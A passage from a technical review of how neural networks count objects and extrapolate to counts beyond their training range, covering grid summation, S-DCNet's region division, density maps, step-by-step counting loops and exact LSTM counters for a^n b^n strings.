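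The errors of detect and glance grew quickly once a picture contained more than five objects of a category. Both grid methods did better, and seq-sub's lead over aso-sub was clearest between 11 and 15 objects. All the methods undercounted more often than they overcounted.

Accuracy also depends on the size of the grid. A grid with a single cell amounts to glance, and a very fine one resembles detection, because hardly any cell contains more than one object. For aso-sub, the best grid on PASCAL was 3 by 3. A 5 by 5 grid was slightly worse and a 7 by 7 grid much worse, presumably because a small patch of a bus's side is hard to recognise as part of a bus. Since finer grids did worse despite supplying more training examples per picture, the nine examples from a 3 by 3 grid are unlikely to be the only reason aso-sub beats glance. Seq-sub did slightly better with 5 by 5 on PASCAL but did better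 with 3 by 3 on COCO.

### What the sum guarantees

None of these results shows extrapolation. The training and test photographs came from the same collections, so the high counts in the test set were rare in training but not new. Adding up the counts from each cell made the model more accurate on these rare high counts.

The design of aso-sub nevertheless gives a reason to expect extrapolation. Suppose an engineer trains it on pictures with up to 10 objects and then shows it 18 objects spread evenly over the nine cells. Each cell contains two objects, as did many cells in the training pictures. If the model counts them correctly, it answers 18, although no training picture had that total. It cannot follow the rule min(n, 10), which caps the answer at 10, without miscounting cells it has learnt to count. In Wilson's terms this is a restriction bias, because the model class contains no function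 that counts every cell correctly and still stops at 10.

The argument holds only if the number of objects in each cell is within the training range. If all 18 objects fall in one cell, that cell is outside the range and aso-sub has no advantage over glance. The cells must also look like the training cells, and their errors must not accumulate in the sum.

The guarantee is weaker for seq-sub, which also adds up nine numbers, but each number depends on the whole picture. An LSTM could keep track of how many objects it has already passed and output zero for the remaining cells once it reaches 10. This would cause no error on pictures with 10 objects or fewer, so the sum alone does not rule out min(n, 10). Even without such a shortcut, the LSTM's hidden state after 15 objects may differ from every state it reached in training, so the context that helps with half a person can be out of distribution.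 It is an open question whether this happens in practice, because Chattopadhyay and colleagues did not train seq-sub on a restricted range of counts.

### Dividing until the counts are small enough

Xiong, Lu and colleagues (2019) argue in *From Open Set to Closed Set* that methods with a fixed grid, such as aso-sub, cannot handle a cell that contains too many objects. They call the bounded range of counts seen in training the closed set and the unbounded range possible in use the open set. Their network, S-DCNet (Spatial Divide-and-Conquer Network), keeps dividing a region until the count in each part falls within the closed set.

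S-DCNet starts with patches of 64 by 64 pixels. A classifier assigns each patch to a count interval: exactly 0, above 0 and up to 0.5, and so on up to a cap, C_max, with one last class for everything above the cap. The network outputs the middle of the chosen interval, or C_max for the last class. It also divides the patch into quarters and applies the same classifier to each.

A further part of the network, the division decider, gives each quarter a weight between 0 and 1. The network uses these weights to merge the two levels:

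D₁ = (1 − W₁) ∘ avg(C₀) + W₁ ∘ C₁.

Here C₀ is the count for the whole patch, avg(C₀) spreads it equally over the quarters, C₁ holds the four separate counts, W₁ holds the four weights, and ∘ denotes multiplication quarter by quarter. A weight of 0 keeps a quarter's equal share of C₀, and a weight of 1 replaces it with that quarter's separate count.

Suppose the cap is 10 and a patch contains 18 objects, with 6, 5, 4 and 3 in its quarters. The classifier can output at most 10 for the patch, or 2.5 per quarter. If all the weights are 0, the total stays at 10. If they are all 1, the total is 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 18. If they are all 0.5, the quarters get 4.25, 3.75, 3.25 and 2.75, which add up to 14. The method deliberately introduces an error through the cap and relies on the division decider to remove it.

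One division may not be enough. If a patch has 40 objects, with 16, 10, 8 and 6 in its quarters, the quarter with 16 also exceeds the cap, and the total after one division is 34. The network can divide again with the same rule,

Dᵢ = (1 − Wᵢ) ∘ avg(Dᵢ₋₁) + Wᵢ ∘ Cᵢ,

and count the four parts of that quarter separately. Each division multiplies the number of regions by four, so a patch with C* objects needs at least log₄(C*/C_max) divisions, rounded up. This is a minimum for evenly spread objects. It gives 1 for the patch with 40 objects, which in fact needs 2.

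S-DCNet raises the limit on the count per patch but does not remove it. After N divisions, the maximum is 4ᴺ × C_max objects per patch, or 160 when C_max is 10 and N is 2. The total for a whole photograph has no fixed limit, because larger photographs contain more patches.

S-DCNet divides the feature map, the grid of features that its convolutional layers produce, rather than the photograph. Enlarging and reprocessing every piece of the photograph would take much more computing power and blur the image. The drawback for extrapolation is that the features for one quarter also depend on pixels outside it, so a familiar number of objects can have unfamiliar surroundings, as in seq-sub. Other methods divide the image itself. *AFreeCA (2024)*, for example, uses a density classifier to choose which regions to split before it combines the local counts. A program can also use the same procedure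 with a large pretrained model.

### A test outside the training range

Xiong and colleagues tested extrapolation directly with synthetic images of biological cells. They trained on 500 images in which every 64 by 64 patch contained 0 to 10 cells, then tested on 500 images with 0 to 20 per patch. An ordinary regression network and an interval classifier without division did well up to 10 cells per patch, but their errors rose rapidly above that. S-DCNet remained accurate over the whole range.

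Dividing the patch into quarters makes this possible. A patch with 20 cells has an average of 5 per quarter. If cells are placed at random, about 8% of the quarters in 10-cell training patches contain 5 or more, so the classifier had seen enough such quarters to learn to count the cells in them.

How the network learned when to divide is less obvious. No training patch exceeded the cap, so the division decider had no examples that required division. It learned from a loss on the merged count, which favours division wherever the quarter counts are more accurate, including below the cap. For patches with more than 10 cells, the decider also had to extrapolate, and the low errors suggest that it did. This is good evidence that the idea can work, though the images were simple and the objects did not become smaller or harder to see as their number grew.

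In a follow-up with the same main title, Xiong, Lu and colleagues (2020) looked more closely at counts just above the cap. Their new version, SS-DCNet, was no better than the plain classifier between 10 and 12 cells, and its regression variant was no better than plain regression between 10 and 16. The plain classifier's answer of 10 is off by only 1 when the true count is 11, and division helps only once the undivided answer is further off.

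### When division reduces the error

The follow-up includes a proof of when this happens. Let f(x) be the average relative error on regions with x objects, so that f(8) = 0.1 means that the count is off by 0.8 on average when there are 8 objects. Without division, the average error on a patch with C* objects is C* × f(C*). With division into regions that hold c₁, c₂, … objects, the total error cannot exceed the sum of the regional errors. On average that sum is c₁f(c₁) + c₂f(c₂) + …, and since the cᵢ add up to C*, it is at most

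C* × (the largest value of f between 0 and C_max).

Division therefore reduces the average error if f(C*) is larger than every value of f within the closed set. Suppose the relative error is at most 10% for counts up to the cap of 10. After division, the error on 18 objects is then at most 1.8, whereas a classifier that answers 10 is off by 8.

The proof assumes that a region from a crowded patch is as easy to count as a separate training patch with the same number of objects. This assumes much of what a user would want to know, because crowded regions often contain smaller objects that hide one another. The proof also uses relative errors, which are undefined for empty regions. If a network reports 0.05 objects in every empty region, these errors could add many false objects to the total for a large picture, and the bound would not cover them.

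### How much real crowds show

The most detailed results for S-DCNet come from ShanghaiTech Part A, a set of dense crowd photographs, 300 for training and 182 for testing. Xiong and colleagues compared S-DCNet with simpler models that used the same convolutional layers. They reported mean absolute error, the average difference between the predicted and actual number of people in a photograph.

| Model | Mean absolute error |
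|---|---|
| Interval classifier without division | 77.4 |
| Regression without division | 68.9 |
| Regression with division, no cap | 66.6 |
| Regression with division and a cap of 22 | 64.7 |
| S-DCNet (interval classifier with division) | 58.3 |

Dividing lowered the regression model's error by only 2.3, and the cap lowered it by another 1.9. Replacing regression with classification gave the largest reduction, 6.4. Without division, however, the classifier performed worst, because it could report no more than 22 people in a patch. Division seems to help here mainly by making a capped classifier usable. Xiong and colleagues suggest that classification handles the shortage of dense patches in the training data better than regression does.

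They also present the results on real crowds as evidence that a network can learn from a closed set and generalize to an open one. On UCF-QNRF, another crowd collection, they set the cap at 8, which they note is only 6% of the maximum of 131.5 people in a training patch (the half comes from people at the edge of the patch).

The cap limits the counts the classifier can output, but dense patches stay in the training data. S-DCNet's training objective includes a loss that compares the merged count with the true count, even for dense patches. According to the paper's supplement, this loss trains the finest level of the network to predict well on those patches. The network was also trained on interval labels for the smaller regions inside them. On ShanghaiTech Part A, the fullest training patch had 148.5 people and the fullest test patch had 136.5, so no test patch was outside the training range.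 Like the COCO results, this evidence is about accuracy on rare dense regions, since only the synthetic test kept high counts out of training.

SS-DCNet makes even more explicit use of dense patches. For every patch that exceeds the cap, it adds a division loss, −log(max W₁), which pushes the largest of the four weights towards 1. No training patch exceeds the cap in the synthetic test, so this loss is always zero there and cannot have helped the network to extrapolate. Even when the loss applies, it does not guarantee a full division. In the example with 18 objects, weights of 1, 0, 0 and 0 reduce it to zero but give a total of only 6 + 3 × 2.5 = 13.5. Full division therefore also depends on the other losses. SS-DCNet also learns how to distribute a patch's count over its quarters instead of splitting it equally. With these changes, the error on ShanghaiTech Part A fell from 58.3 to 56.1.

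### Borders, sizes and accumulated errors

Smaller regions cut through more objects because they have more borders in total, and the surroundings help a network recognise the pieces. On UCF-QNRF, Xiong and colleagues compared cutting the original photographs into squares of 224 pixels with first shrinking oversized photographs. S-DCNet had an error of 104.4 with the squares and 97.7 with the shrunken photographs, even though shrinking discards detail. They attribute the difference partly to the lost context at the edges of the squares and partly to the limited area a convolutional network can process at once. A method that finds objects one at a time can avoid counting fractions of objects, but it must avoid counting the same object twice.

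A region can also contain a familiar number of objects at an unfamiliar size. A photograph often has room for 18 objects only because each is smaller than those in the training pictures. Dividing the photograph brings the counts back into the training range but leaves the objects small. Guan and Loew's networks failed on new sizes, so the small size could cancel the benefit of division. Enlarging each region restores the objects' apparent size but not detail that the camera never recorded.

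Images of the densest crowds show little detail of each person. A 64-by-64-pixel patch containing 131.5 people has about 31 pixels per person, less than a 6-by-6 square, and dividing the patch further does not add any. On ShanghaiTech Part A, S-DCNet's error fell from 76.0 without division to 62.2 with one division and 58.3 with two, then rose to 60.1 with three and 61.9 with four. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the finer levels learn mostly from dense patches, which are too rare to train them well.

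If every one of 100 cells is undercounted by 0.1, the total is 10 too low, whereas independent errors of the same typical size, equally likely to be positive or negative, would put it off by only about √100 × 0.1 = 1. An engineer can measure a shared error on validation pictures and subtract it, but a correction that works for sparse pictures may be wrong for crowded ones. Objects in crowded pictures hide one another, so the undercount per cell is probably larger.

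### Density maps

Crowd-counting researchers mostly use density maps, in which each region is a single pixel. To prepare the training data, a program replaces each marked head with a small blob whose pixel values add up to 1. The network learns to produce such a map from the photograph, and the sum of the map's pixel values is the estimated count.

Additivity alone does not enable density maps to handle crowds of any size. In a synthetic test by Xiong and colleagues, CSRNet, a well-known density-map network, did worse than S-DCNet on patches with more than 10 cells. They attribute this to blobs overlapping when objects are close together. The overlapping values add up to patterns that never occurred in sparse training images, so the individual terms of the sum fall outside the training range.

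The blob width is another built-in assumption. *Object Counting Across Modalities (2026)*, a survey of the field, notes that a fixed width leads to overcounting or undercounting when objects vary in size. It also describes a broader problem, "domain-locking", in which training fixes the blob width, the range of densities and the visual appearance of the scenes together.

Counts beyond the training range are common in practice. *Learning to Count* (Overwater, 2025) explains that crowded pictures are expensive to label, and therefore scarce in most collections, because annotators often have to mark every object by hand. It cites a 2022 experiment by Hobley and colleagues in which 70% of the test images had more objects than any training image, and their counting model's accuracy dropped sharply.

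### Tests with denser pictures

*Face Density as a Proxy for Data Complexity* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) tests a convolutional network that counts faces without dividing the photograph into regions. The network was trained on photographs with 1 to 9 faces, with equal numbers of photographs for each count, and tested on photographs with 1 to 18. On two collections, the average error was about 1.6 within the training range and between 7.5 and 7.7 above it. For photographs with 18 faces, the average prediction was between 6 and 7, below even the training maximum of 9. The predictions had moved back towards 5, the average in the training data, much like the drift towards a constant that Kang and colleagues observed.

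Some of this undercounting may be unrelated to extrapolation. Even after training on the whole range from 1 to 18 faces, the same network undercounted the fuller photographs, and CSRNet's errors rose with the number of faces. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates conclude that a higher count makes a picture inherently harder. For CSRNet, this holds for absolute errors but not for relative ones. On one collection, its average error was 1.71 for 1 to 6 faces and 3.09 for 13 to 18, roughly 49% and 20% of the average count in each group. The proof about division concerns relative errors, so these photographs do not obviously meet its condition. In ShanghaiTech Part A, by contrast, CSRNet's relative error on patches increased strongly with density, so division is more promising for dense crowds.

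Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates did not train CSRNet or any image-dividing network on 1 to 9 faces alone, so their experiment cannot show whether adding up counts from small regions would have prevented the collapse.

Transfer from sparse to dense crowds comes closer to testing this. Xiong and colleagues trained SS-DCNet on ShanghaiTech Part B, which shows fairly uncrowded streets, and tested it on the dense crowds of UCF-QNRF. Its error was 166.5, compared with 281.7 for the interval classifier without division and 230.3 for plain regression. Regression is the fairer comparison, because the classifier could report no more than 7 people per patch. On ShanghaiTech Part A, the same networks differed much less: SS-DCNet's advantage over regression nearly disappeared (130.0 against 133.9), and its regression variant did slightly worse than plain regression. When SS-DCNet was trained on UCF-QNRF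 and Part A, its errors were 81.9 and 56.1 respectively, so division recovered only part of the accuracy lost in transfer.

These collections differ in more than density. *Granular Ball Guided Stable Latent Domain Discovery for Domain-General Crowd Counting (2026)* lists viewpoint, lighting and background among the changes that make crowd counters less accurate. Dividing an image can bring the count in each region back into the training range, but it does not correct for a new camera angle. Part B also contains some patches with up to 83 people, so this test does not exclude all high counts from training.

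Another way to prepare a network for dense crowds is to train it on synthetic ones. *L2HCount* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) shifts a copy of a sparse photograph sideways and blends it with the original. The result has about twice as many people, often partly hidden behind one another, and adding the two sets of labels gives the correct annotation. This method uses additivity in the training data rather than in the architecture. After training on Part B, the system had an error of 97.6 on Part A, compared with 121 to 144 for five ordinary crowd counters. When those five trained on Part A instead, their errors were between 54 and 63.

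L2HCount's accuracy depends on more than the blended photographs. An earlier method, MPCount, had an error of 99.6 without them, which rose to 121.8 when Xu, Yin and colleagues added them to its training data. Blending makes heads transparent and blurs them into the background, which doesn't happen in real crowds. L2HCount benefits from the blended photographs only because an additional component uses features from the sharp originals to show the network where the heads are. Without that component, its error was 123.3.

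## Counting objects one at a time

Adding counts over regions works as long as no region contains a number of objects not seen in training. Counting one object at a time extrapolates further because each step deals with a single object. A program finds an unmarked object, marks it, adds one to the total, and repeats until every object is marked. An ordinary counter can do the adding, so a network only has to learn to find objects, mark them and decide when to stop.

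The loop has no built-in maximum, but each step has to work on inputs that may be new. A network trained on pictures with up to 10 objects has never processed a picture with 11 marks, or one with 18 unmarked objects. It will extrapolate only if it processes each object the same way however many others there are. The sizes, shapes and spacing of the objects, and any hidden state, must also stay similar to those in training.

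### Errors over many steps

If each step succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of getting through 10 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. For 100 steps it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise that to 90%, each step would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

The size of the error depends on which part of the step fails. Suppose there are 100 objects, and each time the program counts one, there is a 1% chance that the mark does not stick and the object can be counted again. The average total is then 100/0.99, or about 101. Now suppose the marks always stick, but before each object there is a 1% chance that the program stops too early. The average total is then 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63. Both programs give exactly the right answer 37% of the time, so they would get the same score on a test that measures only the share of exact answers.

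Assuming that errors are independent is optimistic. A misplaced mark stays in memory and can cause errors at every later step. Objects are also usually closer together in pictures that contain more of them, which makes each step harder.

### Training a single step

A recurrent network trained on whole counts could in principle learn this loop. Gupta, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2018), in *Inductive Visual Localisation*, argue that it often will not, because nothing in its training forces the hidden state to act as a list that can keep growing. They replaced the hidden state with a memory map, a grid the size of the picture with a small peak at the centre of every object counted so far. The network takes the picture and the map and predicts how the map should change.

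The correct map for any step follows from the annotated positions of the objects. Gupta and colleagues could therefore train the network on single steps instead of whole counts. Their loss for one step is

−log p(yₜ) + γ‖mₜ + Δmₜ − mₜ₊₁‖²,

where yₜ is the correct output (0 for "one more object", 1 for "finished"), mₜ is the current map, Δmₜ is the predicted change, mₜ₊₁ is the correct next map, and γ sets the balance between the two terms.

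Objects in a picture have no natural order, so no single object is the correct one to count next. The network therefore predicts a peak at every unmarked object, and the program picks one of them at random and adds it to the map. The decision to stop depends only on the highest value in the network's prediction, so one remaining peak has the same effect as nine. A stopping rule needs this property to work in pictures with more objects.

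Gupta and colleagues trained on pictures with 3 to 5 objects and tested on pictures with 3 to 10 objects of the same kind, using coloured shapes in one experiment and aeroplanes in aerial photographs in another. The network trained on single steps still worked above 5, while an LSTM with the same image-processing layers, trained on whole counts, failed. The first network was less accurate at higher counts, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to crowding that did not occur in the training pictures. If they are right, the extra errors came from object spacing outside the training range, not from the larger count itself.

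A simpler experiment in the paper's appendix gives a cleaner result. Both networks learned to read rows of shapes, one row per step, from images with exactly three rows, and both read three rows perfectly. Error was measured as the number of corrections the output needed, relative to the length of the right answer. With 20 rows, the network trained on single steps had an error of 0.02%, while the network trained on whole images had an error of 86% because it always produced three rows.

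The method has two drawbacks. Someone has to annotate the position of every object, as with the grid methods. The network is also trained on correct maps but is later given maps it made itself, so a peak that lands beside an object instead of on it produces an input unlike any in training. Few such errors can build up in counts of up to 10, so these tests don't show how well the method would work with 100 objects.

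### Stopping at a requested number

Psychologists test young children's counting with the give-N task, in which an adult asks for, say, five objects and the child hands them over. Dulberg, Webb and Cohen (2021), in *Modelling the development of counting with memory-augmented neural networks*, trained networks on a simplified version with requests for 1 to 10 items. As in Gupta and colleagues' experiments, they then tested the networks on larger numbers, in this case 11 to 15.

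The input was a row of 40 places, each holding an object (1) or nothing (0). At each step the network either selected a place or signalled that it had finished. When it selected an object, the program changed that 1 to a 0. Because the program marked the counted objects, the main difficulty was stopping at the right moment. The network learned from rewards. It received 5 points for finishing with the requested number and otherwise a penalty equal to the difference.

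Dulberg and colleagues also gave the networks a count sequence. A separate module, trained beforehand, represented each number from 1 to 15 as a vector and supplied the next vector at each step, much as a child recites number words. The request was a vector from the same list. The networks therefore already had the sequence up to 15 and only had to extrapolate its use in fetching objects.

The main model, a variant of the Emergent Symbol Binding Network, combines an LSTM with an external memory that stores vectors in pairs. At the start, the memory stores the requested number with a key, a second vector that the LSTM produces. At each later step, the memory compares the current number with the stored ones and returns mostly the key of the closest match. When the recitation reaches the requested number, the memory returns the key from the start. The LSTM has to learn to stop at that signal,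 a single rule that can work for 13 as well as for 7.

The model extrapolated to requests for 11 to 15. Dulberg and colleagues then replaced the memory with a single number, given to the LSTM as input, that measures the similarity between the current count vector and the requested one. This version did even better, so the comparison seems to be the assumption that matters. The similarity peaks when the two numbers agree, whatever they are. Like the sine and cosine features in the experiments by Aguilar and colleagues, it maps new values into the training range. The simpler version is less general, however, because its designers decided in advance which two vectors to compare.

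A plain LSTM and a transformer, which received the count vectors without a comparison, did not extrapolate at all, but they are weak baselines. Dulberg and colleagues trained 30 copies of each model and checked how many ever reached 66% accuracy on each number from 1 to 10. All 30 copies of the memory model and of the similarity version did, compared with 25 of the LSTMs and only 3 of the transformers. Because the transformers had barely learned to fetch ten objects, their results are not a useful test of whether transformers can extrapolate to twelve.

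The memory model also received the count vectors directly, so it could have learned a separate response to each number. It did not, and Dulberg and colleagues suggest the reason is that the memory's signal arrives just before the decision to stop, whereas the request arrives many steps earlier and has less influence on learning. If so, the memory acts as a soft bias in Wilson's sense.

The model cannot go past 15 because its count sequence ends there. Dulberg and colleagues compare it to a child who has memorised some number words and cannot count past them. Adults count further by using a rule to combine digits, and this model has no such rule.

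### The same counts with unfamiliar objects

Each step of the loop also relies on recognising an object. Plain convolutional networks did badly in several studies that kept the counts within the training range and changed only how the objects looked.

Zhang and Wu trained a network on 16 different counts between 1 and 30, then tested it with 50% more variation in object size. Accuracy fell from 95.6% to 64.2%. It was still 95.3% for a single object but only 36.3% for 30. In the examples they plotted, the wrong answers clustered around the correct number, so the network could still roughly estimate the count.

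As well as changes in size and shape, *Cognitive Deficit of Deep Learning in Numerosity* tested changes in colour and outline. Its network, trained on one to six white circles, had to count black circles on a white background and white rings on a black one. It counted the black circles correctly 42% of the time. It nearly always overcounted the rings, labelling a single ring as two in 65% of cases and as three in 35%, but it counted six rings correctly 98.9% of the time.

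In *Towards Generalization in Subitizing with Neuro-Symbolic Loss using Holographic Reduced Representations*, Alam, Raff and Oates (2023) explain this odd success. The network could not answer higher than six, so it would be right about six even if it always overcounted. They repeated the tests of size, shape, colour and outline with a different loss. This loss gives each count two random vectors, a key and a value, and combines them into one vector by an operation that can be approximately reversed. The network learns to output the combined vector for the right count. To read the answer, a program applies each key in turn to the output and picks the count whose value it recovers best.

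The table gives average accuracy for one to five objects, calculated from Alam and colleagues' results. It leaves out six because of the overcounting.

| Change from the training circles | Convolutional network, standard loss | Convolutional network, holographic loss | Vision transformer, standard loss | Vision transformer, holographic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger circles | 92% | 95% | 81% | 84% |
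| Squares | 71% | 94% | 59% | 60% |
| Triangles | 36% | 73% | 49% | 50% |
| Colours swapped | 45% | 27% | 1% | 10% |
| Rings | 6% | 1% | 21% | 47% |

The new loss helped the convolutional network with new shapes and the transformer with rings, but it made the convolutional network worse when the colours changed. Alam and colleagues observe that networks trained with it rely more on the edges of objects. The convolutional network did no better on rings, however, where relying on edges might be expected to help. The loss treats the six counts as unrelated labels, so it contains no assumption about number, and why it helps remains unclear. The convolutional network's figures for the standard loss exactly match those in the earlier study. If Alam and colleagues took them from there, other differences in training may account for part of the improvement.

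### Why better training pictures did not solve it

*Cognitive Deficit of Deep Learning in Numerosity* also tried to remove the problem by changing the training images. The researchers replaced every picture with a drawing of its edges, so that black, white, filled and hollow objects all looked alike, and trained the network on many shapes. They also scaled the objects so that total edge length was about the same for every count, which stopped the network from using it to infer the count.

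The network then counted new drawings of the same kind well, but it failed when the objects became 50% larger or smaller. It took five enlarged objects for four in 97% of cases, and it overcounted small ones. The reason is simple arithmetic:

total edge length = number of objects × average edge length per object.

If the total edge length is the same for every count, objects in pictures with more of them must have shorter edges, and the network can use object size as a clue to the number. If the average edge length is the same instead, the total rises with the count, and the network can use that. The same problem may explain why Guan and Loew's networks failed on new sizes even when the total area of the objects was constant.

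The researchers conclude that no preparation of the training data can force a network to learn what an object is. This seems too strong, because although the two quantities cannot both be independent of the count, both become poor clues to it if object sizes vary widely enough.

### Shrinking each object to a point

The same study describes a recurrent network that solves the problem by design. It has six 3-by-3 patterns (54 weights), each of which matches an edge pixel that can be removed without splitting its object. The network removes all matching pixels and repeats this until nothing changes. The number of objects stays the same throughout, and each object without holes shrinks to a single pixel, whatever its size or shape. Summing the remaining pixels then counts the objects, and this is the only kind of counting that Guan and Loew's simplest network extrapolated.

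The design assumes that objects have no holes, so it could not count the rings. It also treats each connected group of pixels as one object, so it would count two touching objects as one.

Gradient descent could not find the 54 weights. Training did not converge from random starting values, and it moved away from the correct weights even when it started very close to them. The researchers attribute this to the loss, which jumps abruptly near the solution. They succeeded only when they trained separate networks to remove one layer of edge pixels, identify connected objects and count them. As with Gupta and colleagues' memory map, people had to supply the steps before a network could learn them.

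Alam and colleagues take the hand-designed network as proof that convolutional networks can represent the right solution. If so, the cause of their failure would be the loss or the optimisation. But the hand-designed network repeats its layer as many times as a picture requires, while the plain network in these tests passes each picture through five convolutional layers once. The plain network may therefore be unable to represent the solution, whatever its weights.

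### Separating what from where

People usually move their eyes when they count, so the brain has information about where each glance landed as well as what was there. Thompson, Sheahan and Summerfield (2023), in *Learning to count visual objects by combining “what” and “where”*, gave a recurrent network both kinds of information. For each of six glimpses, the network received a small patch of the picture and the coordinates of the patch's centre. In training, it also had to mark which places in the picture contained an item, and it derived the count from this map.

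In tests of new appearance, the number of items stayed between 2 and 6, as in training. After training on the digits 0 to 4, the network scored above 96% on the digits 5 to 9, on new shades of grey and on both changes combined. A convolutional network of the same size did much worse on all three tests.

*Zero-shot counting with a dual-stream neural network model* (Thompson, Sheahan and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger version. Each picture contained 1 to 5 copies of a letter, and the test pictures again differed from the training pictures in appearance. The networks were trained on the letters B to E, then tested on F, G, H and J at different brightness levels. In a harder task, the networks also had to ignore up to two copies of the letter A. On familiar letters without distractors, the convolutional network scored 99.9% and the two-stream network 99.0%. The table shows how both networks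 and several altered versions did when the letters and the brightness were both new. Guessing would give 20%.

| Network | Without distractors | With distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Both streams | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| Both streams, no training on the map | 85.3% | 93.9% |
| Positions only | 80.4% | 42.1% |
| Contents only | 48.0% | 52.7% |
| Convolutional network | 63.0% | 25.5% |

The network needs both streams, the contents of its glimpses and their positions. Because letters can be identical, two glimpses of an F could show two letters or the same one twice, and only the positions can distinguish these cases. The network needs the contents because a glimpse often falls between two places where a letter might be. Recurrence alone did not help, as a recurrent network that received the whole picture at every step scored 42.9% without distractors.

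The comparison favors the two-stream network, however, because a program that knew where the letters were chose where the network looked. The program placed glimpses around the letters, with at least one for each. The network therefore did not have to find unfamiliar objects, which is a large part of the difficulty in counting them. The coordinates also look the same for an F as for a B, so half of the network's input stayed within the training range. With the positions alone, the network still scored 80.4%, well above the convolutional network, which had no such help.

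According to the methods in a preprint by Thompson and colleagues, the network reached 95.5% accuracy with distractors after the part that recognises letters had first been trained on all the letters and brightness levels, including those in the test. Without this earlier training, accuracy fell to 42.9%. The result therefore shows that the network could count letters it had learned to tell apart from an A, but not that it could count letters it had never seen.

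This network cannot count beyond its training range either. Its output layer has five units, one for each count from 1 to 5, and its 12 glimpses can visit at most 12 letters one at a time. Its map has 36 places, so a program that added up the occupied ones could report larger numbers if the network received enough glimpses and the map stayed accurate in pictures with more letters.

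## Counting in sequences: recurrent networks and transformers

A sequence presents its items one at a time in a fixed order, so a network that counts the letters in a string only has to store a number and change it correctly at each step. It does not have to find objects, choose the next one or remember which ones it has counted.

Many experiments use strings of the form aⁿbⁿ, in which n copies of a come before n copies of b, as in aaabbb. A network that recognises these strings has to check that the number of b's equals the number of a's.

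### An exact counter in an LSTM

In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) show how an LSTM can do this with exact arithmetic. One of its memory cells follows the rule

cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ.

Here cₜ is the cell's content after step t. The forget gate fₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old content the cell keeps. The input gate iₜ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of the proposed change gₜ the cell adds, and gₜ lies between −1 and 1. If the weights hold both gates at 1 and make gₜ equal to +1 for every a and −1 for every b, the cell counts up and then down:

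| Letter | f | i | g | Cell content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | +1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| a | 1 | 1 | +1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| a | 1 | 1 | +1 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| b | 1 | 1 | −1 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| b | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

After aaabb the cell would hold 1, and after aaabbbb it would hold −1. The string abab also ends at 0, so the network needs another cell to record whether an a has followed a b. Setting the input gate to 0 makes the counter ignore a letter, and setting the forget gate to 0 as well resets it.

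In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the same weights work for any n until the total exceeds about 16.8 million, beyond which the computer can't store every whole number exactly. Reading the total is harder because the rest of the network usually receives tanh(c), not c itself. Since tanh(c) is 0 only when c is 0, the network can easily detect that the counter has returned to zero. But tanh(10) and tanh(18) both round to 1 at this precision, so an LSTM could hold a correct count of 18 and still be unable to output it from this cell.

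The GRU (gated recurrent unit) is a simpler recurrent network that, according to the textbook *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), many people regard as equivalent to the LSTM. Its state follows the rule

hₜ = zₜ · hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ) · h̃ₜ,

where the gate zₜ lies between 0 and 1 and the proposal h̃ₜ between −1 and 1. The new state is a weighted average of the old state and the proposal, so it also stays between −1 and 1 and cannot keep growing by 1. A GRU could halve its state for every a instead, giving 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. It could not double the state again for every b, so counting down would need a second counter. Rounding would also eventually make neighbouring values identical. And the gate would have to stay at exactly 0.5, which is harder to learn and maintain than an extreme value such as 0 or 1.

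Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU on aⁿbⁿ with n up to 100. The LSTM worked up to n = 256. The GRU made mistakes even within the training range, accepting strings with one extra b once n exceeded 38. On aⁿbⁿcⁿ, with n up to 50 in training, the LSTM worked up to n = 100, while the GRU accepted a string with 9 a's, 10 b's and 12 c's. *Counting in Language with RNNs* (2018) also found that GRUs count less well than LSTMs.

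### Why trained counters drift

An LSTM that can represent an exact counter may still learn an inexact one. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a cell that rises by 0.99 for every a and falls by 0.98 for every b. After n of each letter, 0.01n remains in the cell. At n = 100 the remainder is 1, as if one b were missing. Their trained LSTM made this kind of error above n = 256, where it rejected aⁿbⁿ and accepted strings with an extra b. A mismatch of 0.002 per pair of letters would leave 0.2 at n = 100. The output layer can still give the right answer with such a small remainder, so training on strings up to that length would do almost nothing to correct the mismatch.

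Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) argue in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* that the training objective itself is at fault for the drift. They built an exact LSTM counter by hand, then trained networks of the same design in 3,360 configurations. The best one, trained on strings up to n = 21, was correct up to n = 72 but began to accept strings with one b too few at n = 73. This was just beyond the range of the validation strings, n = 22 to n = 71, which the researchers used to choose the network and to decide when to stop training it.

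The hand-built counter needs large weights, mostly 127 or twice that, to hold its gates at 0 or 1. Standard training often penalizes large weights to encourage simple solutions that generalize, but here the penalty favours an inexact network over the exact counter. Both networks had an error of about 0.358 on the training strings. With a modest penalty on squared weights, the total loss was about 37,200 for the exact counter and 42 for the inexact one. Removing the penalty does not help, because a network trained without one reached a slightly lower error (0.357) than the exact counter by fitting accidental features of the training sample.

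Lan and colleagues recommend another measure of simplicity, minimum description length (MDL). It minimises

|H| + |D:H|,

where |H| is the number of bits needed to write down the network, and |D:H| is the number needed to write down the training data with the help of the network's predictions. They encode each weight as a fraction. By their rule, 127 takes 19 bits, while 0.337, or 337/1000, takes 41, although it is a much smaller number. Under MDL the hand-built counter scored 3,920 and the best trained network 5,880, so this objective prefers the exact solution. The comparison covers only these networks and others close to them, so a better-scoring network that counts wrongly could still exist. Gradient descent also cannot minimise the MDL score directly, because the score jumps when a weight changes slightly.

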